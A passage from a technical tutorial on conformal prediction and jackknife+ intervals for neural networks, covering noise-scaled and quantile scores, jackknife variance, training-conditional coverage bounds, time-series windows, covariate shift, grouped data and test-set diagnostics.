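A user can train the network to estimate how noisy the outcomes are at each input, then correct the estimate with the leave-one-out residuals. This preserves average coverage but does not guarantee coverage in each region. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the leave-one-out form of cross-conformal prediction keeps its guarantee with any score, so the user can replace the absolute error with a score that uses the noise estimate.

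**Scaled residuals.** Train a second model σ̂₋ᵢ, also without point i, to predict the typical size of the error. Then use

Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| / σ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)

and the interval from q⁻{μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − σ̂₋ᵢ(x)Rᵢ} to q⁺{μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + σ̂₋ᵢ(x)Rᵢ}. This interval contains the cross-conformal set, so its coverage is at least 1 − 2α even if the noise estimates are wrong.

If the noise model in the two-group example correctly estimates the noise standard deviations as 1 and 3, the half-widths are 1.64 and 4.93. If it estimates them as 1 and 2, the half-widths are 2.09 and 4.18, which cover 96% of the quiet group and 84% of the noisy group. An imperfect noise estimate can still reduce the difference in coverage between the groups.

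The noise model must not train on the omitted point. Otherwise a flexible model could learn every training error exactly, and all the scaled residuals would be 1. The interval would then be μ̂(x) ± σ̂(x), which covers only 68% of normal outcomes even if σ̂ is the correct standard deviation at new inputs.

The noise model must also be trained on more realistic errors than the network's training errors. Each leave-one-out run can produce these by cross-validation within its n − 1 points. Five-fold cross-validation brings the total to seven networks per run: five for the errors, one for the prediction and one for the noise.

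Quantile regression trains the network to predict a low and a high quantile of the outcome, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, instead of the average. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ times the size of the error when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the size of the error when it is below. At τ = 0.95, the loss for predicting too low is 19 times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that 95% of outcomes fall below.

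Write L̂₋ᵢ and Û₋ᵢ for the two quantile predictions without point i. The score is

Eᵢ = max{ L̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ, Yᵢ − Û₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) }

The score Eᵢ is positive when the outcome for training point i lies outside the two quantiles predicted by the network trained without that point, and negative when it lies between them. The interval runs from q⁻{L̂₋ᵢ(x) − Eᵢ} to q⁺{Û₋ᵢ(x) + Eᵢ} and has the same coverage guarantee. If the quantiles are already correct, the correction is close to zero. If they are too narrow, the correction widens the interval by about the same amount for every input, whereas scaled residuals widen it in proportion to the estimated noise. A network that fits its training data perfectly predicts the same value for both quantiles at every training point, so it may learn little about the noise.

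**Local weights.** Keep the ordinary residuals, but give more weight to those from inputs similar to x. A common choice is

wᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2b²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2b²)

where dᵢ is the distance from x to Xᵢ and b sets the size of the neighbourhood. The half-width is the smallest r for which the residuals up to r have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If b is very large, all the weights are equal and the width is constant. If b is small, only a few residuals count, so the half-width is erratic. With weights, the simple rank argument no longer applies, and the method needs a further correction to guarantee average coverage.

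Colombo compared split conformal versions of these methods on several data sets, with a target of 95% and ten random splits. The results for the two regression data sets were:

| Method | Crime rates: coverage | Crime rates: width | Airfoil noise: coverage | Airfoil noise: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 95.2% | 0.645 | 95.1% | 14.2 |
| Scaled residuals | 94.7% | 0.547 | 95.3% | 14.3 |
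| Quantile predictions | 95.8% | 0.683 | 94.7% | 21.0 |
| Local weights | 93.9% | 0.525 | 94.1% | 13.3 |

Scaled residuals reduced the average width by 15% on the crime data but not on the airfoil data. Local weights gave the narrowest intervals, with coverage slightly below the target.

These experiments do not show which method has the most even coverage. On the crime data, the estimated variance of coverage across inputs was between 0.007 and 0.010 for all four methods. But Colombo estimated the coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours, and a data set of this size gave only about five. Even if every input had exactly 95% coverage, the average of five yes-or-no results would have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 5, or about 0.0095.

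*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive measure of conditional coverage on 12 data sets. Methods designed for conditional coverage came closest to achieving it, but their prediction sets were often larger. The 15% saving in the two-group example is therefore not typical of real data.

### The jackknife variance of a prediction

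Noise models are less useful far from the training data, where the main problem may be that the network's prediction is unreliable. Tukey's standard error measures that unreliability separately. For the line fitted to three points in the leverage example, the leave-one-out predictions at input 10 are 12.3, 13.0 and 10.0, so the standard error is 1.8, compared with 0.18 at input 1.

Seed noise makes this formula hard to use with networks. If each leave-one-out network has its own random seed, the formula also multiplies the seed noise by √(n − 1). With 200 points and seed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise alone produces a standard error of about 1.4. Sharing a seed between runs reduces the problem but may not remove it.

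The infinitesimal jackknife avoids retraining by using influence functions. In the notation of the influence estimate, the change in the prediction at x per unit of extra weight on point i is

Uᵢ(x) = −∇f(x; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

and the variance estimate is

V(x) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Uᵢ(x)²

For the line at input 10, this gives a standard error of 0.99 instead of 1.8, because it uses the training residuals rather than the leave-one-out residuals. So if a network fits its training data perfectly, V(x) is zero at every input, no matter how far the input is from the data.

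Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker (2022), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models*, tried the method on networks with 1 to 20 hidden units, using simulated data sets of 1,000 points. They report that it "rapidly breaks down" even for these small networks, although it worked well for ensembles of decision trees. They tested whether confidence intervals contained the average prediction or the true average outcome, which is easier than containing a new outcome.

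Theoretical support is better for kernel ridge regression, which very wide networks can resemble. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) gives an exact formula for V(x) in this case and proves that the estimate is consistent. *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions* (2020) adapts the jackknife to recurrent networks for use on sequences, where neighbouring observations are correlated.

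Schulam and Saria used related ideas in 2019 to judge the reliability of individual predictions. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, applied them to classification. They treat the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution, whose covariance is either the infinitesimal jackknife's or a simpler matrix such as the inverse Hessian. This gives each class score a variance that depends on the input, and a high variance pulls the predicted probabilities towards uncertainty. With two classes, a score of μ with variance s² gives a probability of about

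1 / (1 + exp(−μ/√(1 + πs²/8)))

A score of 4 gives 98% if the variance is zero and 86% if it is 10.

Lu and colleagues' method was competitive with ensembles and dropout on standard tests, and better than many methods at detecting inputs unlike the training data. The inverse Hessian worked best, and using only the last layer was often enough. They tuned the overall size of the variance on held-out data, so their results support using V(x) and related quantities to compare uncertainty between inputs, but do not show that the raw size of V(x) is right.

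Like Tukey's standard error, V(x) leaves out the noise. Lei and Wasserman give the usual formula for combining the two, which makes the interval's half-width a multiple of √(σ̂² + V(x)), where σ̂² is the noise variance. A user could divide the residuals by this square root. The simplest way is to compute the square root from one part of the data and calibrate on the rest, which guarantees average coverage of 1 − α even if V(x) is inaccurate.

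### Measuring coverage at different inputs

The impossibility results rule out a coverage guarantee at every input, but users can still detect large differences in coverage with test data. If they know which groups of inputs are important, they can compute the coverage in each. With 100 test points in a group and true coverage of 90%, this estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

For unknown groups, Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the interval contains test outcome i and 0 otherwise, and let h(Xᵢ) be the classifier's predicted probability of coverage. Their recommended measure is the average over the m test points:

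(1/m) Σᵢ sign[h(Xᵢ) − (1 − α)] · [Zᵢ − (1 − α)]

Cross-validation ensures that each classifier predicts only for points it was not trained on. On average, the result is at most the mean absolute difference between the coverage at an input and the target. It reaches that value if the classifier always predicts correctly whether coverage is above or below the target. In the two-group example, it would be about 0.10, since coverage is 10 percentage points above the target in one group and 10 below in the other.

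Braun and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data with eight features, one of which determined the noise. With 1,500 test points, it gave 0.091 for constant-width intervals, close to the true value of 0.098, and −0.005 for ideal intervals. A common alternative, which groups similar inputs and averages the coverage gaps, hardly distinguished the two, giving 0.016 for the constant-width intervals and 0.014 for the ideal ones. Measures of the relationship between width and coverage cannot detect differences in coverage between inputs if the width is constant.

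On eight real data sets, gradient-boosted decision trees detected about twice as much of the deviation as the grouping method, so a result near zero may mean that the classifier is too weak to detect any deviation that exists.

### Measuring whether width ranks errors

A user can also check whether wider intervals go with larger errors by removing the points with the widest intervals step by step and tracking the average error on the rest. In the two-group example, the mean absolute error is 1.6. If the widths are right, removing the half of the points with the widest intervals leaves only the quiet group, and the error falls to 0.8. Constant widths give no basis for choosing which points to remove, so the error stays at about 1.6.

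Another approach is the ranking score that Alaa and van der Schaar used for the discriminative jackknife, which is the area under the precision-recall curve for using interval width to detect the largest 10% of errors. Noise usually keeps this score well below 1. In the two-group example, almost all of the largest errors are in the noisy group, but only about 20% of the points in that group have them, so even the ideal widths score about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for constant widths. The area under the ROC curve is 0.78 for the ideal widths and 0.50 for constant ones. This area is the probability that a point with a large error has a wider interval than a point with a small one, counting ties as half. Both scores are useful for comparing methods on the same data and network, but not across data sets.

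Ranking measures also ignore how much the widths differ. Jackknife+ intervals with a half-width of 3.84 in the quiet group and 3.86 in the noisy group would get the same ranking scores as the ideal intervals but cover only 80% of the noisy outcomes. One can check the size of the differences by sorting the test points into about ten bins by width and comparing the average half-width in each bin with the 90th percentile of the absolute errors there. The two should be close if the target is 90% and the intervals are symmetric around the prediction.

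## Checking coverage on one training set and on changed data

The guarantees for the jackknife+ and CV+ hold on average over many possible training sets, but a user has only one. They also assume exchangeable data, which rules out most time series, many grouped samples and any change in the population after training.

### Coverage for a single training set

Training-conditional coverage is the share of new outcomes that the intervals from one particular training set contain. Write M(D) for the miss rate of the intervals from training set D:

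M(D) = P{Yₙ₊₁ ∉ C(Xₙ₊₁) | D}

An ordinary coverage guarantee limits only the average of M(D) over training sets. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case under a 90% guarantee, in which the intervals contain every new outcome for nine out of ten training sets and none for the tenth.

For split conformal prediction, Vovk had already ruled this out in 2012. With m calibration points, at least a share 1 − δ of data sets satisfy

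M(D) ≤ α + √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

Bian and Barber proved a similar result for CV+ with K folds of n/K points each:

M(D) ≤ 2α + √(2 log(K/δ) / (n/K))

The table shows the coverage that these bounds guarantee for at least 95% of data sets when α = 0.1:

| Points | Split conformal, half held out | CV+ with 10 folds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.5% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 88.3% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 89.5% | 77% |

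Both bounds rely on the data points being independent. Once a network is fixed, its errors on points it did not train on are independent of each other, so its errors on a large held-out fold are distributed much like its errors on new points. Neither bound requires symmetric training. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the factor of 2 remains in the CV+ bound because even the average miss rate is only guaranteed to be below about 2α.

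In the jackknife+, each fold is a single point, which gives almost no information about the errors of the network trained without it. The residuals also depend on each other. Bian and Barber proved that the jackknife+ can have no useful training-conditional guarantee without further assumptions. If exact input values do not recur, there is a symmetric training procedure for which coverage is almost zero on at least a fraction α − 6√(log n / n) of training sets.

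A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose all outcomes lie strictly between −1 and 1, the target coverage is 80%, and every input includes a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. The trained model adds the input's digit to the digits of all its training points. It predicts 0 if the sum ends in 0, and 2 otherwise.

When a leave-one-out model predicts its omitted point, the sum includes all n training digits, so the sum is the same for every omitted point. In one training set out of ten, this sum ends in 0. Every leave-one-out model then correctly predicts about 0 at its omitted point, and all the residuals are below 1. At a new input, the new digit replaces the omitted one. The sum still ends in 0 only if the two digits are equal, as they are for about 10% of the models. The other 90% predict 2, so their lower values are above 1. The lower end of an 80% interval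 is about a fifth of the way up the sorted lower values, so it is also above 1, and the interval misses every outcome. With more than ten possible digits, the share of training sets that produce such intervals can approach α.

Ordinary regression methods do not behave like this, so Bian and Barber also ran a simulation using ridge regression with a penalty close to zero. For each of four feature counts (125, 250, 500 and 1,000), they drew 200 training sets of 500 points and measured the miss rate of each set's intervals on 1,000 new points. The target coverage was 90%.

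With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the jackknife+ miss rates stayed close to 10%. With 500 features, equal to the number of training points, a large share of the training sets had miss rates well above 10%. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them. With 1,000 test points, sampling error would rarely push the measured rate above 12% if the true rate were 10%. In Barber and colleagues' earlier least-squares simulation, the jackknife+ had covered 90% on average even in this unstable setting. The later results show that such an average can include training sets with very different coverage.

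At 500 features, 20-fold CV+ had the opposite problem, with miss rates consistently far below 10%. Split conformal prediction's miss rates stayed near the target for every number of features, even at 250, where its training was unstable because it used only half the points.

### Stability when several points change

Because the jackknife+ failed only where the regression was unstable, Bian and Barber suggested that stability might be enough to guarantee training-conditional coverage. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved that it is. They measure how much the prediction at a new input changes on average when m points join a training set of n − 1 points:

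β = E|μ̂ₙ₋₁(X) − μ̂ₙ₋₁₊ₘ(X)|

If we widen the jackknife+ interval by γ at each end, then its miss rate is below

α + 3√(log(1/δ) / (2 min{n, m})) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3)

for at least a share 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3) of training sets.

The proof estimates M(D) as the share of m hypothetical additional points that the intervals miss. This estimate is accurate only if m is large, so stability to a single added point is not enough for a useful bound at a fixed sample size. The proof then compares each leave-one-out model with one also trained on the m additional points, and stability keeps their predictions close.

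The interval has to be wider because small changes in the predictions can move its ends. If many outcomes lie exactly at an endpoint, a tiny shift could leave all of them outside the interval. Liang and Barber also prove a bound for the ordinary interval, but it requires the outcome to have a bounded density on average over inputs. Its error term also shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of β.

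These bounds are useful only for very large data sets. With five-nearest-neighbour prediction, most predictions do not change when a few points are added, so a version of the theorem applies without widening the intervals. But even with a million training points, α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and m = 400, it guarantees only that the miss rate is below 65% for at least 81% of training sets.

For large samples, stability to one added point is enough to control the miss rate. If the average effect of adding one point goes to zero as n grows, so does the share of training sets whose miss rate exceeds α by more than a vanishing amount. One point is enough because m can grow slowly enough in the proof that the combined effect of m points also vanishes. The interval must still be widened slightly, by an amount that shrinks to zero, unless the outcome has a bounded density.

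Users cannot verify stability from limited data, so these theorems are mainly useful for understanding when the jackknife+ is likely to be reliable. Users can measure the coverage of their own intervals directly by testing them on new data.

### Time series: leaving out a window

When a point is left out of a time series, the model still trains on the observations just before and after it, which can make its outcome much easier to predict. A forecasting model can train only on earlier observations, so its task is harder than the leave-one-out problem, and the leave-one-out residuals are then too small.

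*Leave a Window Out* demonstrates this with a series in which each observation is the sum of two successive random shocks, Xₜ = ωₜ₋₁ + ωₜ. The task is to predict the next observation, Yₜ = ωₜ + ωₜ₊₁, by averaging the outcomes of the two nearest neighbours of Xₜ. Each shock is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, so the prediction set is a ball instead of an interval.

When d is large, the nearest neighbours of a point in the middle of the series are the points just before and after it, because each shares a shock with it. Their average outcome is ½(ωₜ₋₁ + ωₜ + ωₜ₊₁ + ωₜ₊₂), which includes half of each shock in Yₜ, and the prediction error is about √d long. The newest point has no point after it, so its second nearest neighbour is unrelated and the error is about √(2d) long, or 41% longer. With d large, these lengths vary little relative to their size, so a ball with a radius based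 on the leave-one-out errors misses almost every new outcome.

The leave-a-window-out method removes the later neighbours too:

1. For each training point k, train a model without points k to k + τ.
2. Record the model's absolute error at point k.
3. Train the full model on all points, and use the quantile of the recorded errors as its margin of error.

Earlier points stay in the training set because a real forecast can use them too. In the example, removing the later neighbour raises the typical error at point k to √(2d), the same as for the newest point. The method needs as many training runs as the jackknife, which is the special case τ = 0.

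The window should be at least as long as the range over which observations depend on each other. Users can estimate this range from knowledge of the process or from autocorrelations, or compare a few window lengths on validation data. *Leave a Window Out* gives no automatic rule for choosing the length while preserving the coverage guarantee.

The theory requires a symmetric training procedure that remains stable when a block of points is missing. Suppose that removing a random block of τ + 1 points changes the error on the new outcome by more than t with probability at most ν. For a stationary series in which each observation is a moving average of the latest shock and q earlier ones, a window of at least q, with the interval widened by t at each end, gives coverage of at least

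1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n

With five nearest neighbours and τ = 5, ν is 30/n and t is zero. For a 90% target, the bound is about 65% with 2,000 points and 87.5% with 200,000.

More general series need a longer bound that also depends on how quickly the dependence fades. With 200 points and τ = 5, as in the paper's main simulation, that bound guarantees nothing, so the evidence at this sample size comes from experiments.

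The simulation used 50-dimensional observations, a 90% target and 500 trials. The leave-a-window-out method had coverage close to 90% with all five predictors: ridge regression, nearest neighbours, a random forest, kernel regression and a neural network with 20 hidden units. The jackknife's coverage was too low with several of them, most clearly ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Split conformal prediction also had coverage close to 90%, but its prediction sets were much larger.

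Two tests on real data used the previous 24 observations to predict the next one, with a window of 20. On hourly road occupancy in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 100 training points per trial, the jackknife mostly did well. On solar power production in Alabama, with 300 training points, its coverage with nearest neighbours fell well below 90%. Leaving out a window brought coverage back near the target.

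Cross-validation with many folds has the same weakness as the jackknife. On a simulated series with dependence over ten steps, prediction sets from 100 folds of two points each contained the true value too rarely, while five large folds gave wider, more conservative sets. CV+ folds on a time series should therefore be long continuous stretches, because randomly assigned folds would leave most of a point's neighbours in the training set. Points at the edges of a continuous fold still have neighbours in the training set, and the CV+ guarantee does not extend to dependent data.

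### When the distribution of inputs changes

A hospital may train a network on its own patients and then use it at a clinic whose patients are older. If patients with the same profile have the same distribution of outcomes in both places, only the mix of inputs has changed, which is called covariate shift. The residuals from the hospital's patients are still informative, but too many of them come from younger patients.

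The correction weights each residual by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among training inputs)

A ratio of 2 means that the input is twice as common in the new population. In *JAWS* (2022), Prinster, Liu and Saria combine these weights with the jackknife+. At a new input x, point i receives the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

The upper end of the interval is the first of the upper values μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ, sorted from smallest to largest, at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. The lower end comes from the lower values in the same way, counting down from the largest. The new point's weight, w(x) divided by the same total, is placed at +∞ for the upper end and −∞ for the lower end. If all the ratios are 1, the result is the ordinary jackknife+ interval.

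In the earlier two-group example, with noise of standard deviation 1 or 3, suppose that 90% of new inputs are noisy instead of half. The unweighted half-width of 3.85 then covers only 82% of outcomes. Weighting the residuals by the likelihood ratios, 0.2 for quiet inputs and 1.8 for noisy ones, raises the half-width to 4.78 and restores 90% coverage.

*JAWS* proves that the weighted interval has coverage of at least 1 − 2α under covariate shift. The proof follows the tournament argument for the jackknife+, but weights each point by its likelihood ratio because the points are no longer equally likely to be the new one.

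The theorem assumes that the user knows the exact ratios, which is rarely true. Users commonly estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). Errors in this estimate can lower the coverage below the guarantee.

Large ratios also make the interval less precise, because a few residuals carry most of the weight. If the training weights add up to 200 and the new input has a ratio of 30, the new point's share is 30/230, or 13%. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the interval is infinite. Weighting cannot help when the new inputs never occur in the training data or when the same input now leads to different outcomes. In either case, the user needs new labelled data.

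### Duplicated and grouped data

If a data set contains exact copies, removing one copy leaves the other in the training set. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, this lowers coverage in the same way as memorised pretraining data does. If 30% of the training points have copies but new points do not, a 90% interval covers only about 86% of outcomes. Removing all but one copy of each point before training fixes the problem. Near-copies, such as successive frames of a video, cause a milder version of it and are harder to find.

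Grouped data can have a similar effect. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, consider a study that samples classrooms and then several children from each. The aim is to predict the test score of a child from a classroom outside the study. When one child is left out, the network can still learn from that child's classmates, but the training data will include no classmates of the new child.

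Suppose a student's score is the sum of a classroom effect and individual variation, each with standard deviation 1, and the network learns the classroom effects perfectly from classmates. Its leave-one-out errors then have standard deviation 1. For a new classroom, even the best possible prediction has errors with standard deviation √2, so a 90% interval built from the leave-one-out errors covers only about 76% of outcomes.

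Lee and colleagues extend the jackknife+ by leaving out whole groups. With G groups, the user trains G networks and computes each group's residuals with the network trained without that group. Each residual from a group with N points receives the weight 1/((G + 1)N), so every group has the same total weight. The remaining weight of 1/(G + 1) is assigned to an infinite residual. The interval contains the outcome of one point from a new group with probability at least 1 − 2α if the groups are exchangeable, the points within each group are exchangeable, and the training procedure does not depend on the order of the groups or of the points within them.

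Leaving out one group at a time takes fewer training runs than leaving out one point at a time, but the number of groups limits the precision. A finite interval with α = 0.1 needs at least nine groups, even if each contains thousands of points. If each group consists of repeated measurements of one input, a variant of the method also keeps the average of the squared miss rate across inputs at or below 4α².

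When the network predicts for a new child from a classroom already in the study, leaving out whole classrooms would make the residuals too large, because the network can learn from that child's classmates. The data a user leaves out should match what will be missing when the network makes real predictions.

### Testing the intervals on new data

A labelled test set measures the coverage of the intervals from the user's own training set, whether or not the assumptions of the theorems hold. The check has five steps:

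1. **Collect a fresh test set.** It should resemble the cases where the network will be used, such as later dates, new classrooms or patients from the new clinic. The user must not train or tune on it, or use it to choose among interval methods.
2. **Measure coverage and width.** Count the outcomes inside the intervals, and record misses above and below them separately. Report the average width as well, since very wide intervals can reach any coverage.
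3. **Compute the sampling error.** With N independent test points and true coverage c, the standard error of measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/N).
4. **Compare subgroups and time periods.** Choose the subgroups before looking at the results, and report the number of test points in each.
5. **Repeat the whole procedure on other splits, if affordable.** This shows how much coverage varies between training sets.

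If the true coverage is 90%, measured coverage will fall within the following ranges about 95% of the time:

| Test points | Standard error | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 84% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

One hundred points are enough to detect a serious failure. If true coverage is 80%, the chance of measuring 90% or more is below 1%. Telling 88% coverage from 90% takes a few thousand points.

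These figures assume independent test points. If 1,000 points come from 20 classrooms of 50, and misses within a classroom have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.95 to about 2.3 percentage points. The user can account for this by computing coverage in each classroom and estimating the standard error from the variation between classrooms.

When many subgroups are compared, some will have low measured coverage by chance. If ten subgroups of 100 points each all have true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage will average about 85%. A second test set can show whether a low value is real.

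Repeated splits separate the effect of the training set from the sampling error of the test. Suppose coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 20 splits with 1,000 test points each. Sampling error accounts for 0.95 points, so differences between training sets account for roughly √(3² − 0.95²), or 2.8 points. The true variation may be larger, because the splits share many training points. With 200 training points, 20 splits take 4,000 training runs for the jackknife+ and 200 for CV+ with ten folds. Splits should keep groups together and preserve time order. Random splits of the original data cannot show whether the population has since changed.

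The pattern of the misses can help to find the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The jackknife is much narrower than the jackknife+ | Unstable training or seed noise | Retrain the full network with several new seeds |
| Coverage is right on average but low in one group | Noisier outcomes or larger model errors in that group | Scale the residuals or calibrate the group separately |
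| Coverage is low from the first forecast onwards | Later neighbours made the residuals too small | Leave out a window after each point |
| Coverage declines over time | Changing inputs or outcomes | Compare old and new inputs, then reweight or retrain |
| Coverage is good on random splits but low for new groups | Other members of the group stayed in the training set | Leave out whole groups |
| Many leave-one-out residuals are almost zero | Copies, warm starts or memorised pretraining data | Remove copies and retrain from clean starting weights |
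| Most misses are on one side | Skewed outcomes or consistently biased predictions | Use the asymmetric interval |
| Coverage varies widely between splits | Unstable training or too few residuals | Average several networks or use split conformal prediction |
| Coverage is far above the target | The minmax method, seed noise or unstable CV+ networks | Average over seeds or compare with split conformal prediction |

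If coverage is too low and the test set has at least several hundred points, the user can use it as a calibration set for split conformal prediction without retraining the network. Coverage will then be at least 1 − α on average for new cases exchangeable with the calibration points, even if the training data came from a different population. Checking the new intervals requires another test set, because the old one determined their width.
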